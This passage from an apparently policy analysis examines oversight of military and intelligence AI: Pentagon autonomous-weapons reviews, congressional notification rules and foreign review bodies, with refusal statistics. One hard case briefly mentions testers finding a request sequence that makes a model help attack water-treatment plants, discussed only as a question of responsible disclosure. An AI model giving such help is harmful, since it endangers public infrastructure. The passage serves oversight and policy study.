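If a new counter-drone system would save two lives a month, delaying it for a three-month review would lead to six deaths. The review would have to prevent more than six deaths on average to be worthwhile. A one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would kill 60 people would only offset the deaths from the delay.

Fielding weapons hastily can also cause deaths. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that weaker reviews risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident so that the host country would restrict American forces' use of its bases. A similar accident happened in 2003, when highly automated Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq,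 killing three airmen.

But the Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, so a longer review before fielding might not have saved them. Accident reports also leave out the people whom a delayed weapon would have protected. Hegseth's argument is therefore a strong one against long delays before fielding, but not against continued inspections once soldiers are using a weapon.

### Directive 3000.09

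The Pentagon's main internal check on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding:

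| Stage | Who approves | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgment, limits attacks to an intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | The weapon has passed realistic tests that allow for enemy action; operators can understand it and switch it off; engineers can correct it quickly; monitoring and a full legal review are in place |

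A weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits must stop or request input from the operator. If the military substantially changes the algorithms, targets or setting of an approved weapon, it needs both approvals again.

The directive requires human judgment but not a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person could assess the battlefield and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself.

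Many systems never reach the senior officials:

- The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons.
- Weapons that find and rank targets need testing but no senior review, as long as an operator selects the targets.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack need no senior review if they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones.
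- The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

Software that proposes buildings to bomb therefore needs no senior review if an officer picks from its list, even if the list is long and the officer has seconds to check each entry.

All the senior reviewers work for the department. One of the three officials who approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, whose duties include the Barrier Removal Board. The working group that supports the reviewers admits only federal employees and serving troops. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the group was part of "good governance" and that senior reviewers still made the final decision.

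There is no public record of the reviewers refusing a weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) repeats that statement and reports that officials later declined to discuss particular weapons, though one said reviews had begun. The armed services may have proposed no fully autonomous weapons before 2019, perhaps because they wanted to avoid the review. They may also have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

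Congress should know more than the public. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive or waiving its requirements. A law summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory also requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The report must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

The rewrite that Trump ordered in June still seems to be unpublished, but American diplomacy gives a hint of its direction. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats pushed in September to delete several safeguards from a UN text on autonomous weapons. The deleted passages called for weapons to work predictably and reliably, and for people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. Several resembled parts of the 2023 directive.

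### Legal reviews and inspectors general

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires countries that have joined the protocol to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974. Lawyers can reject a weapon or approve it only for certain uses.

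Reviewers apply existing law, which can lag behind technology. In 1988 the US Army's lawyers concluded that using lasers as anti-personnel weapons would be lawful. Seven years later, states agreed a treaty banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. With AI, developers may also retrain a system after lawyers have approved it, and governments can disagree about whether software that recommends targets is a weapon. Article 36 doesn't require governments to publish their reviews, and few do, so outsiders can't tell how often lawyers reject a weapon.

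Inspectors general can investigate and recommend but cannot veto a weapon, so they have no refusals to count. They can still find serious faults in secret work. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general criticised the agency's secret interrogation programme in a classified report, and soon afterwards the agency temporarily suspended its harshest methods. The public could not read much of the report until 2009.

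Inspectors general have limited independence. The defence secretary can block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, for example if it concerns operational plans or intelligence, but must give Congress the reasons. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

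Defenders of internal review can fairly reply that a lack of refusals proves little, since engineers may fix a weapon before the review meeting or drop it because they expect a "no". Military reviewers also probably understand weapons better than most outsiders. But someone independent of the department would have to examine the reviews to establish that they are strict, so it would be circular to exclude that person on the assumption that they are.

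### Who should decide

Members of Congress are also elected, so the fifth premise does not by itself favour the executive. The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command shows how the executive might proceed without Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command must be authorised by statute. Yet the project's leaders wrote on 30 November that if Congress did not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

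They could reply that "available" authorities are ones the secretary lawfully holds, and that a legislature cannot command troops. Both points are fair, but an outside reviewer doesn't have to command anyone. If a reviewer reports that a targeting system confuses ambulances with military trucks, the commander still decides what to do. The fifth premise is a much stronger argument against giving an outsider a veto than against letting one only inspect and report.

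The argument for lighter outside scrutiny is stronger when the scrutiny comes from vendors than when it comes from public bodies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Even if that is right, it doesn't mean a company should set the limits. But a president still needs to know whether commanders follow the rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 has no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement for its bans on censorship and unauthorised surveillance, and leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads.

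### Three hard cases

Suppose a program detects an intrusion at a military base and has five seconds to stop it. No outsider could approve the response in time, but one could examine the program's limits months earlier, including which networks it may touch and how operators switch it off. These limits matter most if the program can disable the attacking computer, because the attacker might be using a hijacked hospital computer. The speed of the response also makes the earlier check more valuable, because nobody would have time to correct a mistake before it did harm.

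Attackers change their methods daily, and defenders must update the program just as fast. Requiring a reviewer to approve every version would make the program useless. The reviewer could instead approve limits on the program once, let engineers change anything within those limits, and read the logs afterwards. Directive 3000.09 would not require any of this because it excludes cyber capabilities.

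Suppose testers find a sequence of requests that makes a model help break into water-treatment plants. Publishing the sequence would be reckless because it would show attackers what to do. Software researchers usually report such flaws privately to the manufacturer and publish after a fix, often with a 90-day deadline. A deadline works less well for AI because the developer may not know how to remove the weakness, and competing models may have it too.

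Attackers could learn where to start just from a statement that a model failed a water-system test. The government might reasonably publish only who tested the model and what broad subjects they covered. Someone outside the testing agency would still need to read the full results, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the developer had fixed the flaw. Those results would be worth stealing, which is a good reason to admit very few readers and make them work in a secure room.

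A hospital and an intelligence agency might buy the same model, the hospital to summarise patients' notes and the agency to summarise intercepted messages. If the model sometimes drops the word "not", either could make a terrible mistake. Hospital testers can publish that fault without revealing anything about the agency's work. The agency has good reason to hide its messages, instructions and modifications, but these concern its use of the model rather than the model itself.

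Deciding whether to disclose a fault is harder if the agency finds it first. A warning would help the hospital, but it might also help an enemy write messages that the agency would misread. American officials already face a similar choice when they discover a software flaw and must either tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret to use for spying. The agency could tell the developer in confidence, and the developer could correct the model for every customer. Someone outside the agency should check how it makes that choice, because the hospital's patients bear much of the risk if it stays silent.

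### Publishing, speed and independence

The five premises get their force partly from running together three conclusions: a case against publishing, a case for speed and a case against independent review. Real or possible arrangements combine these in different ways:

| Arrangement | Publishes findings | Delays use | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency publishes its own test results after fielding | Yes | No | No |
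| Senior Pentagon officials approve a weapon | No | Yes | No |
| A cleared outsider approves a system's limits before use | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cleared outsider reads the logs afterwards | No | No | Yes |

If publication helps adversaries, that is a reason only against public disclosure. If delay causes deaths, that is a reason against any review that must finish before the system is used, whether the reviewers are internal or external, so it favors internal reviewers only if they are faster. Neither concern is a reason against having an outsider with security clearance read the logs afterwards.

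Only the premises about leaks, internal review and democratic authority bear directly on whether review should be independent. The claim about authority, if true, limits who may give orders but doesn't settle who may inspect. The other two together make a real case against independent review. If internal reviewers already catch everything an outsider would, the outsider adds little except another chance of a leak. That case depends on how good the internal reviewers are, and the public evidence of this is mostly written procedures and officials' assurances.

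## Legislative committees with access to secrets

In 1975 the Senate created a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church to learn how well the American intelligence agencies had been reviewing themselves. Its staff read classified files and questioned officials. Besides the assassination plots and the mail opening, they found that telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for about 30 years. They also found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. These abuses went on under presidents of both parties.

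The committee's final report, in April 1976, also blamed Congress for funding the agencies without checking what they did. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee the next month, and the House followed in 1977. The two committees became the standard example of a cleared overseer, a body outside the agencies that may lawfully see their secrets. They can question officials in closed session, and they write the bill that authorises the agencies' spending.

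### What the executive must report

The strictest American reporting rules apply to covert actions, which aim to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must sign a written "finding" that the action is necessary and report it to both intelligence committees before the action starts. If there is no time to write a finding, the president has 48 hours to produce one. The rule also covers cyber operations run as covert actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018).

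In "extraordinary circumstances", the president can choose to share a covert action finding with only eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The other committee members learn that the finding exists and get a general description of it. The president must give written reasons for the restriction and, within 180 days, either lift it or justify it again.

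The committees cannot veto a covert action. A member who objects can complain to the president or try to persuade Congress to deny the money. Persuading Congress could take months, and the member could not tell most colleagues why they should vote to deny the money.

A president can also skip advance notice if he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. The law sets no number of days. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a secret finding that authorised missile transfers to Iran. Several months later, the Congressional Research Service (2006) reports, the Senate committee's leaders and the CIA's director signed an agreement that promised prior notice when an operation first supplied significant military equipment. The senators did not know about the missiles. A Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings that November, and in 1991 Congress required written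 findings and barred presidents from approving covert actions retroactively.

Military operations have other deadlines and go to other committees:

| Activity | Committees | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence | Before it starts, with the exceptions above |
| Military operation to kill or capture a specific person | Defence | 48 hours afterwards |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence | 48 hours afterwards |
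| Use of an approved cyber weapon | Defence | 48 hours afterwards |
| All offensive and major defensive military cyber operations | Defence | A briefing every quarter |

The defence committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. In 2020, the rule on killing and capturing had a large gap because it excluded Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to a Brookings reference sheet (2020).

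Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines a sensitive cyber operation narrowly. The target must be a terrorist group or a country that the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also carry at least a medium risk of, for example, collateral damage, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the defence secretary chooses to include it. Whether the department has to send a notice therefore depends largely on its own risk estimates.

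Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of a foreign port to stop its cranes. If the CIA runs the operation and the government means to deny it, the intelligence committees should hear beforehand. If the military runs it, the defence committees will probably hear within 48 hours of the attack. If the agent only maps the port's network in case of a future war, they may first hear of it in a quarterly briefing. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argues that the 48-hour rule changes nothing for preparatory operations like this one. None of these rules requires the government to tell the committees that an AI system chose the target.

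Lawyers have argued for years about the line between covert action and "traditional" military activity, which the covert-action law excludes. Chesney (2012), in *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, warned that some exceptionally sensitive operations might fall outside the notification rules because military and intelligence work had merged. Wall (2012), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, replied that an operation under military command is a military operation, and that legislators had no legal basis for redefining its preparations as intelligence work. In 2018, Congress largely sided with the military on cyber operations by classing clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity. It also required the secretary of defense to include them in the quarterly briefings required by the U.S. Code.

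### The CIA's detention programme

The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into CIA detention is probably the best evidence that a legislative committee can examine a secret programme thoroughly. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and tortured some of them. The committee's leaders first heard about the harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after the agency had used them. Most members got no briefing until September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush told the public.

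The committee opened a full inquiry in March 2009. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. The committee published a summary in December 2014. The staff counted at least 119 detainees, at least 26 of whom the CIA had held wrongfully by its own standards. They also concluded that the methods had not been effective at getting intelligence and that the agency had repeatedly misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress.

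The CIA resisted. In March 2014 the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, told the Senate that her staff faced threats of "legal jeopardy" as they finished their revisions (quoted in eWeek's *Feinstein Goes Public With CIA's Dirty Practices, Snowden Rolls Eyes*). The CIA's inspector general later found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's side of a shared computer network. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but maintained that the programme had produced valuable intelligence. Republicans on the committee objected that the staff had relied on documents without interviewing the officials involved.

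The inquiry led Congress in 2015 to limit every agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, a limit that a future president cannot undo by executive order. But President Obama had already banned the harsh methods in January 2009, before the inquiry began. The committee established what went wrong and made it harder to repeat, but it did not stop the programme while prisoners were being held.

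### The phone records

Committees with access did much less in the years before the phone-records programme became public. From 2006 the NSA collected records of most Americans' calls under secret court orders, relying on a law that let the government obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The intelligence committees knew about the programme. In 2011 two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned colleagues that the government had a secret interpretation of the law, but they could not lawfully say in public what it was.

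Before Congress voted to renew the law that year, the Justice Department supplied a classified description of the programme for all members to read, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. The committee can choose to share secrets more widely. In February 2024 it voted 23 to 1 to give every member of Congress access to information about a national security threat (House Intelligence Committee, 2024).

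Within a year of Snowden's leaks in June 2013, an independent federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, shortly after an appeals court found it unlawful.

In the committees' defence, most members may have looked at the programme, judged it useful and kept it. If so, they accepted the agency's account of its value, which the privacy board was able to test within months. The committees had the power to know about the programme and could have asked for the same evidence, but no one outside their closed meetings could tell them that their judgement was mistaken.

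### Oversight committees in other countries

Few other legislatures have even this much access to particular operations. Malik and colleagues scored six oversight bodies on whether they have a legal right to secrets, can compel evidence, can meet in private, can publish findings, and have a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six had some legal access to secrets and could meet in private. The exception was India's defence committee, which has no right to classified briefings.

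The authors first took this as encouraging. They then looked at whether each body could receive notice of one specific autonomous cyber operation that was about to start or already under way, and found that at most one could. The laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude exactly this kind of information. The table also includes Canada, which the authors discussed but did not score:

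| Country | Rule on particular operations | Can the committee examine one under way? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president reports covert actions to the intelligence committees | Yes, if it is a covert action |
| Britain | The committee and the prime minister must normally agree that the operation is over | Only if the government allows it |
| Australia | The law excludes past, current and planned operations | No |
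| France | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them | No |
| Germany | The committee oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units | Doubtful |
| Canada | A minister can block review of a current operation if it would do harm | Yes, unless the minister objects |

The British prime minister helps decide whether legislators may examine the prime minister's own government. The Canadian minister also has a veto, but must give reasons for using it, and it expires when the operation ends. France restricts scrutiny of the decision itself the most, because the instructions its committee may not see include the order to launch an operation.

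Malik and colleagues think governments accepted these committees on the understanding that they would not second-guess operations in progress. That is plausible, but they infer it from the statutes rather than from a history of how legislators negotiated them. The British rule is also looser than their summary suggests. The prime minister can ask the committee to examine a current operation, and the agencies can volunteer information about one, so a willing government could send a notice today. In Australia, an independent inspector-general can examine the operations that the parliamentary committee may not.

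Another weakness of the study is that the authors did the scoring themselves and checked it with three copies of a language model, which had not seen the paper. The copies agreed well with one another but matched the authors' exact scores in only 53% of cases. They did agree that one of the six bodies could receive the notice. However, copies of the same model are likely to misread a statute in the same way, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a second reading by specialists in each country's law.

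Malik and colleagues also missed two American provisions. They contrast the 48-hour notice for lethal operations with the quarterly briefings on cyber operations, and conclude that the defence committees never get reports on individual cyber operations. Section 395 of the U.S. Code has required such reports for sensitive operations since 2017, and section 396 requires one after the use of a cyber weapon. The rules still differ in timing, since a covert action needs notice beforehand, while the military can report a cyber attack after it has ended.

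### Whether Congress knew about Stuxnet

Malik and colleagues support their case with three cyber operations, none of which is a good example of AI. NotPetya, a Russian program that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, was ordinary self-spreading code. Public accounts of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American infrastructure, mainly describe hackers using software already installed on their targets' computers. Neither Russia nor China has an oversight committee comparable to those in the study.

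Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, a program that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. President Obama received regular updates and authorised each further step. In 2010 a coding error let the program spread beyond the plant to computers around the world. Officials suspected that the Israelis had modified the code, but could not tell the president whether Americans had helped. Obama let the attacks continue, and a newer version soon disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges.

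According to Malik and colleagues, no congressional committee heard about the operation before the attacks. They cite Sanger's book, but the article he adapted from it doesn't mention Congress at all. The other public evidence points in different directions:

- Senator John McCain said in June 2012 that the White House had "never" briefed lawmakers, according to AFP's *US senator slams White House over cyber leaks* (2012). He was the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee and not one of the eight leaders who receive the most restricted notices.
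- Feinstein said she had learned more classified information from the book than as chair of the Intelligence Committee, according to KQED's *David Sanger's 'Confront and Conceal'* (2012). The blog post emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details* took this to mean that she had received some briefing, though a poor one.
- In late 2007, congressional leaders agreed to pay for covert operations against Iran under a finding aimed partly at its nuclear ambitions, according to a New Yorker article summarised by Reuters. The attacks on Natanz began in 2008, so that finding may have covered them, but the report does not mention a cyber weapon.

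Rosenzweig (2012), in *The Stuxnet Story and Some Interesting Questions*, wondered whether officials had labelled the programme intelligence gathering to avoid the covert-action rules. Nobody has answered him publicly. A few leaders may well have received notice before the attacks, and the claim that no committee did is unproven. Even if Feinstein was briefed, her remark is discouraging, because it means she learned more from a journalist's book than from the official notice.

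### Notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a notice, due within 72 hours of authorisation, for autonomous offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. It would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects and confirm that someone had assessed whether the harm was proportionate, but it would leave out the underlying intelligence. Committee members would then question officials to test their account, since a false story is harder to keep up in person than on paper. Afterwards, the committee would publish a censored summary.

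The proposal includes a rule borrowed from Canada to protect operations in progress. A minister could postpone the committee's review while the operation ran, but would have to give reasons and allow the review afterwards. The committee would have the record in the meantime, so officials could not quietly lose or rewrite it.

They answer three objections:

- **The notice could expose secrets.** It would contain conclusions and not the evidence for them, and committees already handle such material in private.
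- **Governments might avoid using AI for defence.** The duty would apply only to offensive operations. That line may be hard to draw when a defensive program disables the computer attacking it.
- **Officials could avoid the duty by never recording who was responsible for the system.** The authors accept that their basic design has this hole. They would close it by tying the duty to the authorisation itself, which has to exist before anyone can launch the operation.

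An official could also sign one broad, year-long authorisation and let an AI agent carry out hundreds of operations under it, and the committee would get a single notice. The American covert-action law deals with a similar problem by requiring a new notice for any significant change or major new undertaking. A law on autonomous operations would need a similar requirement.

The proposal would not give anyone the power to approve operations in advance. If a general authorised an agent on Monday morning and it attacked that afternoon, the committee might not hear until Thursday. Even so, the proposal would improve on current American law in two ways. The notice period would start at authorisation, which may come weeks before an attack, and the duty to notify would not depend on how risky the department judged the operation to be. Malik and colleagues suggest amending the law on quarterly briefings,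 but section 395 looks like a better starting point because it already requires a notice for each operation.

Congress has paid more attention to weapons than to cyber operations. For example, the record of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's June 2026 defence bill would cover autonomous weapons. A committee could use such a record to check whether officials had described the risks honestly in their notices.

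### Approval by Congress

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, goes much further. Congress would choose some government functions that are especially easy to abuse and ban advanced AI from them by default. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home.

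To use AI in one of these functions, the president would send Congress a detailed plan covering the system, its test results, its safeguards and who could operate it. Congress could demand changes, add an expiry date or limit the number of users. It would then vote on an ordinary bill allowing that system. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system could face criminal penalties. Agencies could develop and test systems without this approval, and Congress could exempt simpler kinds of AI in advance.

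O'Keefe compares this with Senate confirmation of senior officials. Human staff limit what a president can do because they can refuse an illegal order, resign or talk to investigators. If a few AI systems did the work of a department, that check could disappear, and the design of those systems might matter as much as the choice of the department's head. Congress can judge a finished system even though it cannot foresee every design decision and write a rule for it, much as senators can judge a nominee's character without being able to define good character in a statute.

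He takes seriously the objection that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. He proposes a new congressional office whose technical staff, some working for each party, would have security clearances and could test systems and read classified proposals. The office would help with expertise, but he admits it probably wouldn't wake Congress "from its current slumber". His main reply on gridlock is that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. That is a reason to want a better Congress, but it doesn't show that the current one would approve useful systems in time.

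Under his proposal, though, a system would stay switched off until Congress approved it, whereas covert actions and emergency powers can usually continue unless Congress intervenes. The president would have a strong reason to answer legislators' questions, but a determined minority in the Senate could block a system for unrelated reasons. Software updates would add to the delay unless each approval listed the changes engineers could make without seeking another. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, and Congress rarely passes anything that quickly.

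Legislatures can decide on individual operations if there are few enough of them. Germany's parliament has voted for decades on armed deployments abroad, which need its approval before they begin except in emergencies, but these missions are few and publicly known. O'Keefe's list also mostly covers functions that could be debated largely in the open, since most of them are domestic. It would leave military targeting and cyber attacks abroad to the notification laws unless Congress added them.

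## Independent approval before use and review after it

There are too many wiretaps for a legislature to vote on each one. In 2024, British judges considered 6,095 applications from intelligence agencies and police forces to intercept communications or hack into devices. Several countries therefore use prior approval, in which an agency needs the agreement of a judge or a small panel before it may act. In standing review, a permanent body of experts may examine an agency's work and report on it, but the agency can start without its permission.

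Both arrangements developed mainly to protect privacy, and nobody designed them for AI. But for years they have given outsiders routine access to secret files, and some of those outsiders publish how often they objected.

### Britain's double lock

British warrants for the most intrusive powers need approval from a secretary of state and then from a judicial commissioner, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). The government calls this the "double lock". A phone tap goes through these steps:

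1. The agency explains whom it wants to monitor, why, and what private material it might collect.
2. A secretary of state decides whether the tap is necessary and proportionate.
3. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews the minister's reasons much as a court would review a disputed government decision.
4. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide.

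In an emergency, the agency can start after the second step, and the judicial commissioner then has three working days to approve or end the warrant.

The judicial commissioners refused 9 of the 6,095 interception and hacking applications, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Across all powers they refused 13 requests. In another 93 cases they asked for more information, and they approved most of these after the applicant answered or revised the request. About 14% of the interception and hacking warrants were urgent. The commissioner's office also made 393 inspections that year, so it could check whether agencies had kept to what the judicial commissioners approved.

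### The Dutch review board

The Dutch equivalent, the TIB, has two members with long judicial experience and one technical expert. After a minister permits an operation, the board asks whether it is necessary, whether the harm is proportionate to the aim, whether a milder method would work, whether it is as targeted as possible, and whether the paperwork meets legal requirements. The intelligence services may not start without the board's agreement. Permission usually lasts three months, and the board reviews each renewal.

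In 2025 TIB judged 4,615 requests and found 206 (4.5%) unlawful. The services amended and resubmitted nearly 70% of these, often with a narrower plan, and the board then approved them. That left 60 operations (1.3% of all requests) that the board never approved. In some of these, the services wanted to spy on people or companies that were not a threat but might hold information about someone who was.

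The board usually decides within a week. In urgent cases, which made up 2.9% of the total, a minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once. If the board later finds the permission unlawful, the service may have to destroy everything it collected.

One refusal shows the value of the technical member. The military intelligence service asked to hack a target without describing the technical risks. The board knew of such risks and refused, because neither it nor the minister could judge proportionality without a description of them. In another case, the board refused a request after misunderstanding how far a minister's permission reached and how the service would filter the data. The Council of State, which hears some appeals under a temporary 2024 law, annulled that refusal.

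### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada's commissioner is a retired judge who works part-time and reviews whole classes of activity. A minister authorises a class in writing, usually for up to a year, and gives reasons. The agency can't begin until the commissioner finds those reasons reasonable.

In 2025 the commissioner, Simon Noël, approved 13 authorisations in full and one in part, and added 33 remarks about matters that concerned him, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). The report's five-year table shows that from 2021 to 2025 commissioners approved 48 of 58 authorisations in full, eight in part and one with conditions, and rejected one.

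The partial approval in 2025 concerned the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which wanted permission for a new class of otherwise illegal acts. Noël found that the minister had not explained how the acts would stay within legal limits, or considered their effect on institutions such as universities and the press. He publishes his decisions, though with heavy deletions.

In *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, Wark counts it as a strength that the office doesn't need a large staff or a resource-intensive search behind the authorisations. That keeps decisions quick, but it also makes the commissioner depend on what the agencies give him. He has no right to cabinet documents, even when the minister relied on them.

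### The American surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of federal judges chosen by the chief justice. It sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. To approve ordinary surveillance, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or works for one.

A letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) contains two official counts for 2025 that give very different impressions of the court. The department counts final applications. It filed 254, and the court approved all 250 that sought electronic surveillance, modifying eight. The courts' administrative office counts the drafts that the government must normally submit at least seven days earlier. Of 257 drafts, the court granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. So the court did not grant 39% of the drafts as written.

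The gap arises because the government often rewrites or withdraws a draft after the court raises concerns. The count of drafts is the better measure of the court's influence, but in it a changed date counts the same as a major new limit on surveillance.

### What a low refusal rate means

The four bodies approve such different things that their refusal rates are hard to compare:

| Body | What it approves | Decisions | Refusals |
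|---|---|---|---|
| British commissioners, 2024 | Interception and hacking warrants | 6,095 | 9 |
| TIB, 2025 | Use of a power, usually for three months | 4,615 | 206, of which 60 were final |
| Canadian commissioner, 2025 | Mostly classes of activity | 14 | 1 in part |
| US surveillance court, 2025 | Draft applications for surveillance or searches | 257 | 3 in full, 15 in part |

A low rate can mean that agencies drop weak requests because they expect a judge to catch them. It can also mean that the judge defers to the agency. Suppose an agency considers 100 operations, ten of which are unjustified:

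| | Deterrence | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests the agency drops | 9 | 0 |
| Requests it submits | 91 | 100 |
| Requests the judge refuses | 1 | 1 |
| Bad requests the judge approves | 0 | 9 |

The refusal rate is about 1% in both columns, so to tell them apart, someone has to look at what happened before the decision or check the approved requests against the evidence behind them.

The American drafts and the British requests for information are evidence of the first kind, and they count against pure deference. In the Netherlands, more than a quarter of the refusals that the civilian service received in 2025 were for avoidable mistakes, such as missing information. The board linked these mistakes partly to the service's decision to do less internal legal checking. The refusal rate rose that year at least partly because the requests got worse, which suggests that good preparation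 had kept it lower before.

The best evidence of the second kind comes from a December 2019 report by the US Justice Department's inspector general on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four, but the inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency, and an FBI lawyer had altered an email about this. The department later conceded that at least two of the four orders had lacked a valid basis.

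The inspector general then audited 29 other applications to see whether this case was unusual. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements. The department eventually told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four of those errors material. The Page case was therefore much worse than the typical one, though the department was judging its own mistakes.

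These findings suggest that a judge can question an application closely and still approve a bad one if the agency has left out a crucial fact. Neither deterrence nor deference describes this problem. The judges saw the FBI's account of its evidence, but only an inspector with access to the files discovered that the account was wrong. The FBI evidently wasn't careful enough, even though it expected questions from the court.

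The surveillance court's handling of phone records does look more like deference. For years its judges, without hearing an opposing lawyer, renewed the bulk collection that an appeals court later found unlawful. In 2015 Congress let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in significant new cases.

The British government has not always been candid with its overseers either. In 2023 the then foreign secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner did not get them until September 2024. A year later, according to his office, IPCO, the prime minister directed him to investigate how false evidence had reached two courts in a case about an MI5 informant known as "Agent X".

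### Three standing reviewers

Standing reviewers can look behind an agency's account, because they choose their own subjects and can follow an operation through the files. Three of them compare as follows:

| | Canada's NSIRA | Australia's Inspector-General | US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything the agencies hold except cabinet confidences | Agency records and premises, and compulsory testimony | Agency records relevant to its work, including classified ones |
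| Appointment | The government, after consulting party leaders | The governor-general, after the prime minister consults the opposition leader | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Removal | For cause | For misbehaviour or incapacity | The statute does not say |
| Technical capacity | A permanent programme of short technical reviews | No use of AI in its oversight as of May 2026 | A computer scientist among its members until 2025 |
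| Binding findings | No | No | No |

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can follow an activity from one department to another. In February 2026 it announced that it would make its technical reviews permanent, after a pilot the year before. NSIRA's *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific CSE Activity* (2026) comes from this programme. Australia's Inspector-General holds inquiries, inspects agencies and hears complaints. The Lawyer Mag's *Parliament passes national intelligence oversight bill* reports that a new law extends the office's remit to all ten of the country's intelligence agencies.

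The American Board has the narrowest mandate, counterterrorism, and cannot issue orders, but it found little value in the NSA's phone records before Congress ended their bulk collection.

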